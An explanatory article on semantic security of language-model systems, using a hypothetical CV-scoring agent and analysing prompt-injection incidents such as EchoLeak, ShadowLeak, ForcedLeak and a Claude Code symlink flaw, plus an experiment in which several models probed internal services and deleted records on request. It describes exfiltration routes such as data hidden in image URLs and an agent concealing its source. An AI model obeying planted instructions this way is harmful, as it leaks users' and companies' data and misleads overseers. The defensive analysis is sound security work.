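# Semantic security of deployed language-model systems

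## What semantic security means for language-model systems

Semantic security, in the field of language models, is the protection of a deployed system against harm that works through the meaning of text. Most computer security deals with flaws in code, where a program mishandles malformed input and an attacker exploits the error to take control of it. A language model can also be attacked through ordinary sentences because it acts on what they mean. A well-formed, readable sentence can be enough to make the system leak a file or approve the wrong payment. Harm can also occur without an attacker, when the model treats a stray remark in a document as an instruction. Cryptographers gave the term "semantic security" a different meaning in the 1980s, and writers on network attacks have used "semantic" in a sense closer to this one since 1994.

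### The parts of a production system

A company might receive four hundred applications for one accounting job and use a program built on a language model to score the CVs. The program reads each CV, gives it a mark from 0 to 100 with a short reason, and emails an interview invitation to everyone above a threshold. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text, and the other parts of the program do everything else. The whole program in real use, including the model, is called a production system.

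The developer who built the program wrote its standing instructions, which tell the model to judge experience against the job description, to disregard age and nationality, and to keep one applicant's details away from the others. The recruiter then types a request. The program adds retrieved documents, which here are the job description, the company's hiring policy and the CV. It may also add memory, which is text saved from earlier sessions, such as a note that this recruiter likes candidates with audit experience. All of this goes into the context window, the single sequence of text that the model reads before producing its next output. The applicant's words therefore appear in the same sequence as the developer's, even though the company would never give an applicant the same authority as its developer.

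A language model acts through tools, which are ordinary software functions. The CV scorer has one that looks up applicants' records, one that stores a score and one that sends email. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026), a study of security bugs in such tools, describes how they connect to the model. A conventional program called the orchestrator gives the model each tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of accepted inputs. The model writes a structured request, for example one that specifies the email tool, an address and a message. The orchestrator parses the request and runs the function, and the result goes back into the context window for the next step. A model that works this way, often through many calls in a row, is an agent.

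The model does not access the database directly. It writes requests in a format that the orchestrator recognises, but correct formatting does not show whose wish a request expresses. Ananto and colleagues tried six orchestration frameworks, and all six ran requests that the model had merely copied from its input just as they ran any others.

Permissions limit what a tool can do. The email tool's account may be able to write to applicants only, or to anyone in the world. The database tool may be able to open the files for one vacancy, or for the whole company. Ordinary software outside the model enforces these limits, and they largely determine how much harm a misled model can do. A CV scorer that can only store a number will at worst produce a bad shortlist, but if the same model can also use the database and send outbound email, the same misreading can send four hundred people's home addresses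 to a stranger.

### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and success rates

Suppose an applicant adds a passage to a CV that is addressed to the model and meant to raise the score. The model reads it along with the rest of the CV and gives a 97. This is indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the model reads while doing a task. The recruiter did nothing wrong and sees only a high mark with a plausible reason. Cisco describes a case called GeminiJack, in which malicious text in calendar invitations and files led Google's Gemini agents to disclose sensitive data without any action by the user.

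In direct prompt injection, the text comes from the user. For example, a recruiter might type a message that gets the CV scorer to ignore the developer's rule about nationality. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its safeguards forbid, as when the recruiter coaxes the scorer into writing malware. One message can do both, and people often use the terms loosely, but a direct injection overrides a developer's rules for one product, while a jailbreak usually overrides rules that the model's maker wants to hold in every product. Indirect injection differs from both because the text can come from anyone who sends the company a CV. The company can vet its recruiters and dismiss a dishonest one, but it can't vet every applicant.

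Researchers measure all three with the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The two ways of counting can give very different results. If testers attack the CV scorer on 50 vacancies with 20 tries at each, and 40 of the 1,000 tries succeed, spread over 30 vacancies, the rate is 4 per cent by attempts and 60 per cent by scenarios. The first figure is closer to the chance of success at a given vacancy for an applicant who can upload only one CV there, and the second is closer to the chance for someone who can submit many CVs under invented names. Reports of the rate also need to state the attacker's goal, since raising a mark by five points is easier than securing an interview.

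An attack success rate near zero proves little on its own, because a program that rejected every CV without reading it would achieve the same rate. Evaluators therefore also report utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with a defence in place.

### Physical, syntactic and semantic attacks

The word "semantic" came into this field from military writing. In *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), Martin Libicki, an analyst who wrote for the US National Defense University, sorted attacks on computer networks into three levels. A physical attack targets the wires, switches and machines. A syntactic attack disrupts the operating logic of the software and makes it crash. A semantic attack leaves the hardware and software intact but inserts false statements into the network as if they were real. Libicki thought semantic attacks might pose the greatest risk and physical attacks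 the least, the reverse of how he expected casual observers to rank them.

One of his examples resembles the CV scorer. A bank uses a program as a loan officer, and the program adjusts its rules to the business coming in. Someone manufactures many requests from would-be borrowers to have their loans paid into accounts at one bank, which is on no register of banks and is a front for illicit arms transfers. Because of the volume of requests, the program relaxes its rules to win the business and accepts the arrangement.

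Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, defines a semantic attack as one in which the system runs and its operators believe it is running correctly, but its answers no longer match reality. The attack on the loan program is an example, since nobody breaks into the program. *Semantic Attacks*, a programmers' guide from the Linux Documentation Project, applies the same reasoning to web addresses that replace a Roman letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Such attacks are hard to defend against because the computers are working correctly. Libicki was fairly relaxed about them. Few automated systems of the kind existed in 1995, and he expected that by the time they did, digital signatures and human oversight would weed out most false input.

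Five years later, in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (2000), the cryptographer and security writer Bruce Schneier credited Libicki with the three levels and presented them as successive waves. He used an example from a few weeks earlier. On 25 August 2000, the press release distributor Internet Wire received a forged email in the name of the technology company Emulex, announcing that its chief executive had resigned and that it would restate its earnings. Internet Wire published the release without checking its source. Financial news services repeated the story, and Emulex's share price fell from $113 to $43.

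According to the complaint of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2000), the forger, a 23-year-old who had recently worked at Internet Wire, faced a loss of more than $97,000 on a bet that Emulex shares would fall. A news service ran a headline at 10:13 in the morning. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price dropped by almost $61, until the NASDAQ exchange halted trading. The SEC puts the temporary loss of market value at $2.2 billion, and Schneier puts it at $2.54 billion. The shares closed that day at $105.75. The forger made more than $241,000 but kept it for only a few days. No machine malfunctioned in delivering the email, publishing the document or matching the orders.

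Schneier defined semantic attacks as those that target "the way we, as humans, assign meaning to content", but in the same essay he argued that the danger is greater for software. People have some instinct for corroboration, while a program takes the narrow input its designers allowed for and has no good way of deciding what would corroborate it. He asked what would happen if someone fed false information to air traffic control or to self-steering cars, and noted that the people who lost most in the Emulex hoax were those with preprogrammed sell orders. Later writers used separate terms for attacks on people and attacks on software. *Semantic Hacking and Intelligence and Security Informatics* (2003), a conference abstract, uses "cognitive hacking" for attacks on the mind of a computer's user and ties semantic attacks to misled software agents.

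Schneier and Libicki disagreed about remedies. Libicki counted on digital signatures, which Schneier called "cryptographic magic wands", along with authentication and integrity checks. The Emulex case is a poor example for Schneier's argument, since the release did not come from Emulex and a check on the sender would probably have stopped it. The CV scorer is a better example, because the CV really came from the applicant, who planted the passage, and the file arrived unaltered. A valid signature would confirm both facts but would not affect what the text does to the model.

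Prompt injection also differs from the attacks either of them described, which relied mainly on false statements. A lie about a degree is a semantic attack in their sense, and it works on a human recruiter as well as on a model. A planted instruction need not contain anything false. It changes what the system is doing, which the 1994 scheme classed as a syntactic attack. Libicki reassured his readers about stray input on the grounds that "Programs act (and can thus mutate), but data is only acted upon", and a year later he advised designers to treat everything from outside as data to parse and never as code to run. A CV is ordinarily data, but a language model may act on instructions planted in it.

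### The cryptographic sense

In cryptography, semantic security is a property of encryption schemes. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced it in 1982. In the journal version of their work, Goldwasser and Micali, in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), require that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the adversary can also efficiently compute without the ciphertext. In symbols, let m be a message drawn from any distribution, |m| its length, E(m) its ciphertext and f(m) any property of it. For every efficient algorithm A that receives the ciphertext and the length, there must be an efficient algorithm A′ that receives only the length, such that the difference

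Pr[A(E(m), |m|) = f(m)] − Pr[A′(|m|) = f(m)]

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the key gets longer. A set of lecture notes, Stony Brook University's *Semantic Security*, gives two examples of such a property: whether the last bit of the message is 0, and whether the message has twice as many 1s as 0s. The ciphertext should give no usable help with either, or with any other question about the content. The definition has an equivalent form, in which an adversary picks two messages, receives the encryption of one and must do no better than a coin toss at telling which, and that form gave cryptographers a practical target for proofs.

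The two senses of semantic security are almost unrelated. The cryptographic property keeps a message secret from anyone without the key, whereas prompt injection uses a message that the intended recipient can read in full. An applicant can send a CV containing a prompt injection under a semantically secure cipher, and the CV can still mislead the language model scoring it once the program decrypts the file.

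### How people use the phrase now

Security vendors have adopted the phrase. In a Cisco post, Raj Chopra, chief product officer of its security business group, argues that firewalls and pattern-matching tools cannot identify the intent behind an agent's actions and that companies need "semantic security focused on intent and context". He says Cisco provides this through "semantic inspection", which analyses agents' messages and actions as they pass. His point about existing tools is reasonable and similar to what Schneier wrote in 2000, but his claim for Cisco's product is a sales argument. Cisco says the product can block prompt injection "even as attackers change their methods", without giving a detection rate or a count of legitimate actions blocked by mistake. The only figures in the post are about the market: 73 per cent of the organisations Cisco surveyed had adopted generative AI,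 and 4 per cent had reached what it calls a mature level of security readiness.

Cisco's usage also includes a particular remedy, a detector that judges what text and actions mean. The broader definition allows other remedies. For example, removing the CV scorer's ability to send email protects applicants' addresses from a planted instruction, even if nothing in the system understands the instruction.

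*ToFu* uses the phrase in a narrower, more technical sense. Ananto and colleagues call something a semantic security bug when a tool accepts correctly formatted input, finishes normally, and breaks a security rule implied by its own description. Their example is a file tool that is described as working within one workspace but opens a file elsewhere on the machine. The CV scorer would have such a bug if its tool for opening one vacancy's applications also opened the payroll. "Semantic" refers here to the documented meaning of an input. The software may treat both a web address and a file location as plain text, but they need different checks. The bug is a missing check in conventional code, and Ananto and colleagues look for it with fuzzing, a conventional technique that runs a program on many generated inputs.

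An attack can combine misleading text with a software bug, as when a passage in a CV makes the model request the payroll file through a tool that lacks an access check. Adding the check would protect the payroll file, but it would not stop a passage that only instructs the model to give the CV a better score.

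## What conventional security tools check and what they miss

A missing access check on the payroll file is the kind of fault that security tools have found in ordinary software for decades, and a company that deploys the CV scorer will normally run the same tools on it. Each tool examines one kind of evidence and compares it with a rule that somebody wrote in advance. If the model obeys instructions hidden in a CV, gives the CV a 97 and sends out an interview invitation, six standard tools will report very little:

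| Tool | What it examines | What it flags | What it reports about the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static code analysis | Source code, without running it | Known dangerous patterns, such as outside input reaching a database command unchecked | Nothing, since the CV is not part of the code |
| Fuzzing | The running program, on many generated inputs | Crashes, memory errors, failed internal checks | Nothing, since the program finishes normally |
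| Web application firewall, signature matching | Requests and files on their way in | Text or bytes that match a known attack | Nothing, unless the wording matches a stored pattern |
| Data-loss prevention | Text and files on their way out | Card numbers and similar formats, listed keywords, confidentiality labels | Nothing, since an interview invitation holds no secret |
| Identity and access management | The account behind a request, and what it asks for | Requests beyond the account's permissions | Nothing, since the scorer may store scores and email applicants |
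| Activity logs | Records of logins, file access and tool calls | Events that match an alert rule or look unusual | Three ordinary entries: CV read, score stored, email sent |

The tools are working as designed. Signature matching would raise an alert if the CV file carried a known virus, and access management would stop a recruiter who tried to open the payroll. All the tools rely on an attack differing from ordinary use in some outward way, such as a malformed request or an account in the wrong place. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* that earlier surveys of web security generally assume that software processes input deterministically and that clear boundaries separate trusted parts from untrusted ones. Neither assumption holds for the CV scorer, because a model may treat the same CV differently on two occasions and the applicant's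 text sits in the same context window as the developer's.

### Code scanners

Many static analysers trace data from where an outsider can supply it to a function that could do damage with it, such as one that runs a database command. They raise an alert if the code has no check along the route. In the CV scorer, the route from the applicant's file to the email tool runs through the model, and no analyser can work out from source code what the model will write after reading a particular CV. An analyser can sensibly treat everything the model writes as untrusted, but it then flags every tool call in the program, including the ones the recruiter wanted.

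Ananto and colleagues compared several scanners on 273 open-source servers that offer tools to language models through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. CodeQL, a widely used static analyser, raised alerts on 95 of the servers. It raised 59 alerts on a server that connects models to Google Workspace. The alerts on that server and on two others the researchers examined closely concerned faults such as logging sensitive values and disabling certificate checks. These faults may be worth fixing, but most have nothing to do with hostile input to a tool.

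The signature rules in Cisco's scanner for such servers flagged 29 of the 273. The rules matched words in the tools' names and descriptions that suggest a powerful function, such as running PowerShell commands or sending Gmail messages. A match shows what a tool can do, but not whether the tool checks its input.

Another scanner, VIPER-MCP, uses a language-model agent to confirm suspected flaws by exploiting them. Four of the 11 exploits it confirmed were on servers whose tools are meant to run whatever code or commands the caller supplies. In those cases, the agent had shown only that the tools worked as intended. The same behaviour in a tool for reading calendars would be a serious flaw, so a scanner needs to account for each tool's purpose.

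### Why fuzzers need a new test of failure

A fuzzer needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding whether a run went wrong. The traditional oracle is a crash, which works well for software where dangerous errors corrupt memory and tend to crash the program. It works badly for the tools that agents use. For example, a file tool that opens a password file outside its workspace still returns the contents and finishes normally, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes counts the run as a success.

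*ToFu*, a fuzzer by Ananto and colleagues, derives its oracle from each tool's description, the text that the model receives about the tool. A language model matches each input in the description to checks from a library of 74. An input described as a file in the workspace gets a check that the file is in the workspace, while a web address gets checks on where the tool connects. The language model also specifies how the tool should respond to a bad input, which may be to refuse it, to return something harmless such as an empty list, or, for a script runner, to accept it. In a second step, the language model prepares about 11 starting inputs per tool, which a conventional fuzzer then varies for 60 seconds.

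The language model does not judge the results. For tools written in Python, *ToFu* records each file the tool opens and each connection it makes, works out the file's true location and compares it with the permitted folder. A file outside the folder counts as a violation however calmly the tool finished. For tools it can't observe from inside, *ToFu* looks for a mismatch between input and outcome:

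V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x), E)

Here x is the input, V(x) means that a check classifies x as hostile, T(x) is what the tool did with x, and E is any evidence of side effects. The tool fails if x was hostile and the tool did not reject it.

*ToFu* reported 508 candidate bugs. Ananto and colleagues reproduced them by hand, threw out 103 that were not vulnerabilities and merged 152 duplicates, leaving 253 bugs in 118 of the 273 servers. In 64 cases, a tool opened files outside its permitted area. In 115, a tool returned hostile text without making it safe to display, and in 58, a caller could write misleading entries into a log. The remaining 16 included bugs that sent data out or ran unintended system commands. During testing, one server deleted files outside its workspace on the researchers' machine, and another closed terminal sessions that did not belong to it.

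When *ToFu* ran without the language model choosing its checks, the number of candidate bugs involving files outside the permitted area fell from about 100 to none. Running all 74 checks on every tool more than doubled the reports, and over 90 per cent of those on the newly flagged tools were false. So choosing the checks required some interpretation of the documentation, even though the tests that followed were entirely conventional.

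Older scanners are still useful alongside *ToFu*. At least one other scanner flagged 110 of the 118 servers that *ToFu* flagged, though not always for the same fault. An audit in which Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed each tool flagged 119 servers, 71 of which *ToFu* also flagged. About a fifth of the servers that only the static scanners flagged had problems such as faulty filter patterns, which those scanners are better suited to finding. *ToFu* also has to get a tool running to test it. On one server, only one of the 123 tools it ran ever returned successfully, because the others needed a login.

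If *ToFu* were run on the CV scorer, it could find the missing check on the payroll. But it would find nothing wrong with the tool that stores scores, because 97 is within the range of 0 to 100 that the tool accepts.

### Firewalls, accounts and logs

A web application firewall blocks requests to a website that resemble known attacks. It works best against attacks such as SQL injection, which need particular characters or commands. A language model can supply those characters itself, after the request has passed the firewall. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a demonstration against the chatbot DeepSeek in which the incoming message contained no readable script, so a filter that looked for scripts in incoming messages would have found nothing. The model's reply did contain a script. The chat page displayed the reply without making it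 safe, so the user's browser would run the script with access to the login details stored in the browser. A page that treats the model's reply as plain text prevents this.

Identity and access management checks whether an account is allowed to do something, but not whether the account's holder wants it done. The CV scorer's account is allowed to send email, and the applicant's account, if there is one, is not. When the applicant's text makes the scorer send an email, the request comes from the scorer's account and passes. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Access management is still probably the most useful of the six tools here, because no wording in a CV can make the scorer open the payroll if its account doesn't have access.

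Logs reveal an attack only if it leaves an entry where the company looks and someone can recognise that entry as bad. ShadowLeak, a flaw in OpenAI's Deep Research agent, might leave no such entry. Researchers showed that hidden text in an email could make the agent search a user's inbox and send what it found to an outside address. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the request came from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request could therefore be missing from both the user's browser and the monitoring software on the company's computers. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There was no public evidence of victims.

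### Secrets that change their wording

Data-loss prevention software inspects the data leaving a company. It typically searches for fixed formats such as card numbers, for listed words, for copies of known documents, or for labels attached to files. If a planted instruction makes the CV scorer email a spreadsheet of applicants' phone numbers, the software could well flag the email.

A filter that searches for a secret works only if the secret keeps its original form, and language models are very good at paraphrasing. *SoK* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy in language models, gives the example of a password that contains the birthdate 2000-04-01. A model that has seen the password might write only that its owner tends to combine her birth year with a spring date. That sentence doesn't contain the password, so the filter lets it through, but it gives an attacker who knows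 her approximate age a short list of guesses.

People can also infer things that no document states. Ma and colleagues define semantic privacy as protection for sensitive attributes that someone can infer from the data, often with outside knowledge. Deleting names, emails and phone numbers does not provide this protection. The CV scorer might write that a candidate left work for seven months in 2023, returned part-time and asks for a job near a particular hospital. The sentence contains no medical term or identifier, but a colleague who knows the candidate could guess that they have a health problem.

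The password example is an illustration, with no measurement of how often such leaks occur. The mechanism is hard to dispute, though, and tightening the filter doesn't solve the problem, because a rule broad enough to catch every remark about birth years and spring would also block a good deal of ordinary correspondence. Labels work better because they apply to whole files. If the company marks the payroll confidential and the software keeps marked files away from the model, the model can't paraphrase the payroll. Once the model has read a file, the information is protected only if the label is also applied to whatever the model writes from that file.

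### EchoLeak, control by control

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In early 2025 researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak that material by sending an employee one email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents. The attack, known as EchoLeak, is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws.

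*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' report, describes how the attack got through Microsoft's defences. The email contained only text, so an ordinary mail filter had no malware to catch. Microsoft also ran a classifier trained to detect instructions planted for the model, but the email passed because it read like a request to a human colleague and never mentioned an assistant. Ravia thinks such emails are inherently hard to detect and adds that good training data for these classifiers is scarce.

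Access control did not block the attack either, because Copilot can read what the employee can read, and the employee was allowed to open the files. To stop data from getting out, Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, since a web address can carry stolen data. The filter recognised the common way of writing a link but missed a less common one that the chat page also accepted. The employee would still have had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot include an image, which a browser fetches by itself.

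The browser's content security policy allowed images only from a list of approved domains. One of these belonged to Microsoft Teams, and a service there would fetch an outside address for anyone who asked. The browser sent the request to Teams, which passed it to the researchers' server with the data in the address. Copilot normally shows which documents it has used, but instructions in the email had also led it to leave the email out, so the employee could not see that the email was involved.

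Only two of the failures involved meaning: the classifier's failure and Copilot's silence about its source. The link filter and the list of domains failed in ways that web testers would recognise from systems without language models. Repairing either would have stopped this version of the attack. In the academic case study *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) report that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the disclosure, and that customers had nothing to install. They say Copilot now strips embedded images and the link format that the filter missed from outside content. This is ordinary filtering and doesn't require the model to be harder to persuade.

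Whether customers could have protected themselves earlier is unclear. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting would have prevented the attack. *EchoLeak*, a question-and-answer page from the same company, Aim Security, mentions that organisations could use data-loss labels or tell Copilot to ignore external email. If the second setting worked as described, it would have stopped an attack that arrived by external email, so the page is more convincing on this point. However, Copilot could not then have used emails from the organisations' own customers and suppliers.

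Ravia calls EchoLeak the first attack on a major AI product that needed no action from the victim. The claim is narrower than some coverage suggested. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier leak from the same product. Researchers reported it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click a link. Amazon closed a similar hole in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. These earlier leaks make it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's view that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak. EchoLeak itself was a demonstration, and Microsoft knew of no affected customers.

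### The Agentforce leak

Agentforce is a platform for AI agents from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records. Many companies that use Salesforce put a public form on their website, and whatever a visitor types becomes a sales record. In 2025 the security firm Noma found that a visitor could put instructions in the form. When an employee later asked the agent about that record, the agent would collect other customers' details and send them to an outside server. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10.

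The form accepted the entry because its purpose is to take text from strangers. Access control let the agent through because it was working for an employee. As in EchoLeak, the last barrier was a list of domains from which the page could load images, and the agent's answer included an image whose address carried the data. Salesforce had let its registration of one listed domain expire, so anyone could buy it. According to Willison, Noma's researchers registered it and watched the records of potential customers arrive in their server's logs. SecurityWeek judged that a real attack would have had a good chance of going unnoticed. The security company Varonis explains that traffic to an approved domain sets off no alert.

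Noma blamed a combination of weaknesses. In its statement, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the model "lacked the ability to distinguish" data from instructions that should come only from trusted sources, and the domain list allowed the output to be sent out. The repairs dealt with the second problem. Salesforce took back the expired domain and corrected the list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that from 8 September 2025 it also began to enforce a list of addresses that agents may use, which each customer's administrators have to maintain.

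Salesforce had already announced, in its *Security Advisories* for August 2025, that its agents must ask a person to confirm certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, to reduce the risk from planted instructions. This helps when an attacker wants to change something, but it would have done little against this leak, because the agent only had to look up records and write an answer.

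An expired domain is an ordinary security failure, and a routine inventory of the company's domains would have found it without analysing any text. Fixing it closed one route for data to leave but did not stop attackers from injecting prompts. In April 2026 the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found further flaws in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that also let attackers extract company data through public forms. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

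### A file link in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs on a developer's own computer and reads and edits the files there. The developer can write deny rules that keep it out of particular files, such as those holding passwords. A symbolic link is a file that points to another, so a program that opens the link gets the contents of its target. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), versions of Claude Code before 2.1.7 could read a file covered by a deny rule if they had access to a symbolic link pointing to it.

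Researchers at Terra Security found the gap and described how an attacker might use it. The attacker publishes a code repository containing a link to a sensitive file, with comments suggesting that the linked file has a bug. When a developer asks Claude Code to examine the repository, it follows the comments to the link. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* describes this as a vulnerability that "operates through meaning".

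That is true of the bait but hardly of the flaw. The deny rule failed for any read through the link, and would have failed even if the developer had asked for the file by mistake. The flaw's record in NVD (2026), the US government's vulnerability database, lists two weaknesses familiar from ordinary software, following symbolic links and improper authorisation. *ToFu*'s containment check resolves symbolic links before deciding whether a file lies in the permitted folder, so a fuzzer with the right oracle can find faults of this kind.

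Anthropic's patch restored the rule. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) notes that users with automatic updates received the patch without doing anything. Comments in a malicious repository can still direct Claude Code to any file that the deny rules don't cover. Developers can guard against that by writing the rules carefully, or by running the agent in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, which Terra also recommends.

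### The case for conventional tools

Security tools had trouble detecting violations of a program's purpose long before language models. Testers call it a business-logic flaw when a program works as written but the result breaks the owner's rules. For example, a shop might let a customer use a one-time discount code forty times. Every request is well formed and comes from a logged-in customer, and a general-purpose scanner can't detect that the discount was meant to work only once. People usually find such flaws by learning what the business intended and then trying to get round it. Libicki's loan program, which relaxed its rules because of a flood of bogus requests, had a similar problem.

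A language model can make such a flaw easier to reach without causing it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a 2025 case in which a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers were predictable, the shop did not limit how many a person could try, and the database never checked whether the order belonged to the person asking. A web page with the same missing check would have leaked the same data. They argue that the model usually plays this role, giving an attacker a way to reach an old weakness behind it.

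TicketOracle, a web application built to test the argument, answers questions about concerts. Its model has one tool, which fetches any web address. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete them. Outsiders can't reach this service directly, and it asks for no password because it trusts requests from its own machine, including the model's.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested seven models in five scenarios in April 2026. In four, the attacker wrote to the chatbot directly and tried to make it probe the machine for running services, reveal user records, delete a record, or make a change through an address that returns an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker planted instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user then asked about the concert. The researchers tested the planted review with both basic and hardened instructions to the model. The hardened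 instructions listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. Each test had ten trials.

| Model | Probe services | Reveal records | Delete a record | Change with empty reply | Planted review, basic | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
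| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With basic instructions, 143 of the 280 direct attempts (51 per cent) succeeded. Three models complied almost every time and two never did. Deleting a record, the most destructive of the requests that produce a visible reply, worked in all ten trials on five models, including GPT-oss, which always refused to reveal the records.

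Hardened instructions stopped all the direct attacks on every model. The list was only text in the model's instructions, and the model had to apply it, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian can't be quite right that the attacks failed because the list catches forbidden addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. When the planted review falsely announced an addition to the list, Llama accepted it in all ten trials, up from six with basic instructions. Ten trials in a single conversation are too few to establish that hardening made Llama worse, but they show that it didn't protect Llama from the review.

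Conventional measures would have protected all seven models equally. The application could have accepted only the name of a concert from the model and built the address itself. A network rule could have blocked requests to the machine's own internal services, and the administrative service could have required a password. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend all of these and rank checks in the application above anything written in the prompt, because they don't depend on the model following instructions.

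The experiment is good evidence for those remedies but weaker evidence that the model usually just carries an attack to an old flaw. TicketOracle was designed with such a flaw, so every successful attack was bound to end in one. The attacks were also not refined against the models that refused, so the zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 don't show what a more persistent attacker could do. And some harms, such as the CV scorer's undeserved 97, need no flaw behind the model.

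### Counting incidents

Published cases are a poor guide to how often real breaches come through the meaning of text and how often through ordinary misconfiguration. Defenders need to know this to decide where to spend their money. Security researchers found EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the Agentforce leak and reported them to the vendors, so these cases reflect where researchers chose to look. The OECD's entry on Agentforce and Copilot Studio uses the word "incidents" for flaws that a security company discovered and the vendors patched.

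Official weakness classes also obscure the part that planted text plays in these flaws. GCVE records Microsoft's class for EchoLeak as general injection, while *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists command injection. Both classes cover failures to neutralise special elements in input. That describes the link filter's failure, but the email got past the classifier because it had no special elements. In June 2026 Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) put another flaw in the same product under command injection. The Claude Code flaw is classed under file links and authorisation. Counting these three cases by official class would make them all look like ordinary software flaws, although planted text played a part in at least two.

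The catalogue of weakness classes now has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. Singh and colleagues matched it and older classes to a list of the ten most serious risks in language-model applications from the web-security organisation OWASP. Every risk except misinformation had at least one counterpart in the catalogue. A counterpart means that the result resembles a known kind of failure, so a scanner that looks for that kind of failure may still miss the cause.

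Even with better labels, a count of breaches would have to handle those with two causes. The Agentforce leak needed both a model that followed instructions in a stranger's text and a domain that Salesforce had forgotten to renew. Classifying it only as a semantic failure or only as a misconfiguration would leave out one cause. A company deciding what to repair would find it more useful to have a record of which controls would have stopped each breach had they worked. For Agentforce, that record would include renewing the domain name, which costs far less than a better model.

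## Why language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

The model's failure in the Agentforce leak resembles SQL injection, which troubled web developers for years. Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection so well that some web developers expect prompt injection to have a similar fix.

### How a database keeps a value from becoming a command

Programs give commands to most databases in a language called SQL. Suppose the CV scorer has a box where a recruiter types a surname to look up matching applicants. A careless developer might have the program build the command by joining the SQL for finding every record with a given surname, an opening quotation mark, whatever the recruiter typed, and a closing quotation mark. The database receives a single string and parses it to work out which parts are commands and which are values. If the typed text contains a quotation mark, the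 value ends there and the database reads the rest as part of the command. A recruiter who searches for O'Brien therefore gets an error message. In an attack called SQL injection, an attacker chooses the text after the quotation mark carefully and may be able to read or change the whole database.

A parameterised query sends the command and the value separately. The program first sends the command with a placeholder for the surname, and the database parses it as a search of one column in one table. The database then takes the surname and compares it with the stored names. The surname never goes through the parser, so it can't become a command. If someone types a valid SQL command into the box, the database looks for an applicant of that name and finds nobody. This works even if nobody recognises the attack, and rewording the attack doesn't help.

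SQL injection took a long time to fade, even with a complete remedy available. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of leaks led to better defaults. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote the post because he had noticed many security professionals with a web background assuming that prompt injection was conceptually similar to SQL injection.

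### One sequence of tokens

The CV scorer's context window has no such separation between command and value. Software splits all the text in the window into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The word "score" gets the same embedding whether the developer or the applicant wrote it.

The numbers then pass through many layers. In each layer, every position in the sequence takes in information from earlier positions through a weighted sum called attention. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. A request to the email tool is a series of tokens produced this way.

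None of these steps corresponds to the database's parser, because the model doesn't fix a command before it processes the CV. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". The CV's tokens enter the same sums that determine whether the next token begins an email request, and they have to, because the score is supposed to depend on the CV.

Surnames are also an easier case than the text an agent reads, because a surname never needs to act as a command. The CV scorer is supposed to follow the hiring policy, which is a retrieved document, so it could not do its job if it ignored every instruction in retrieved text.

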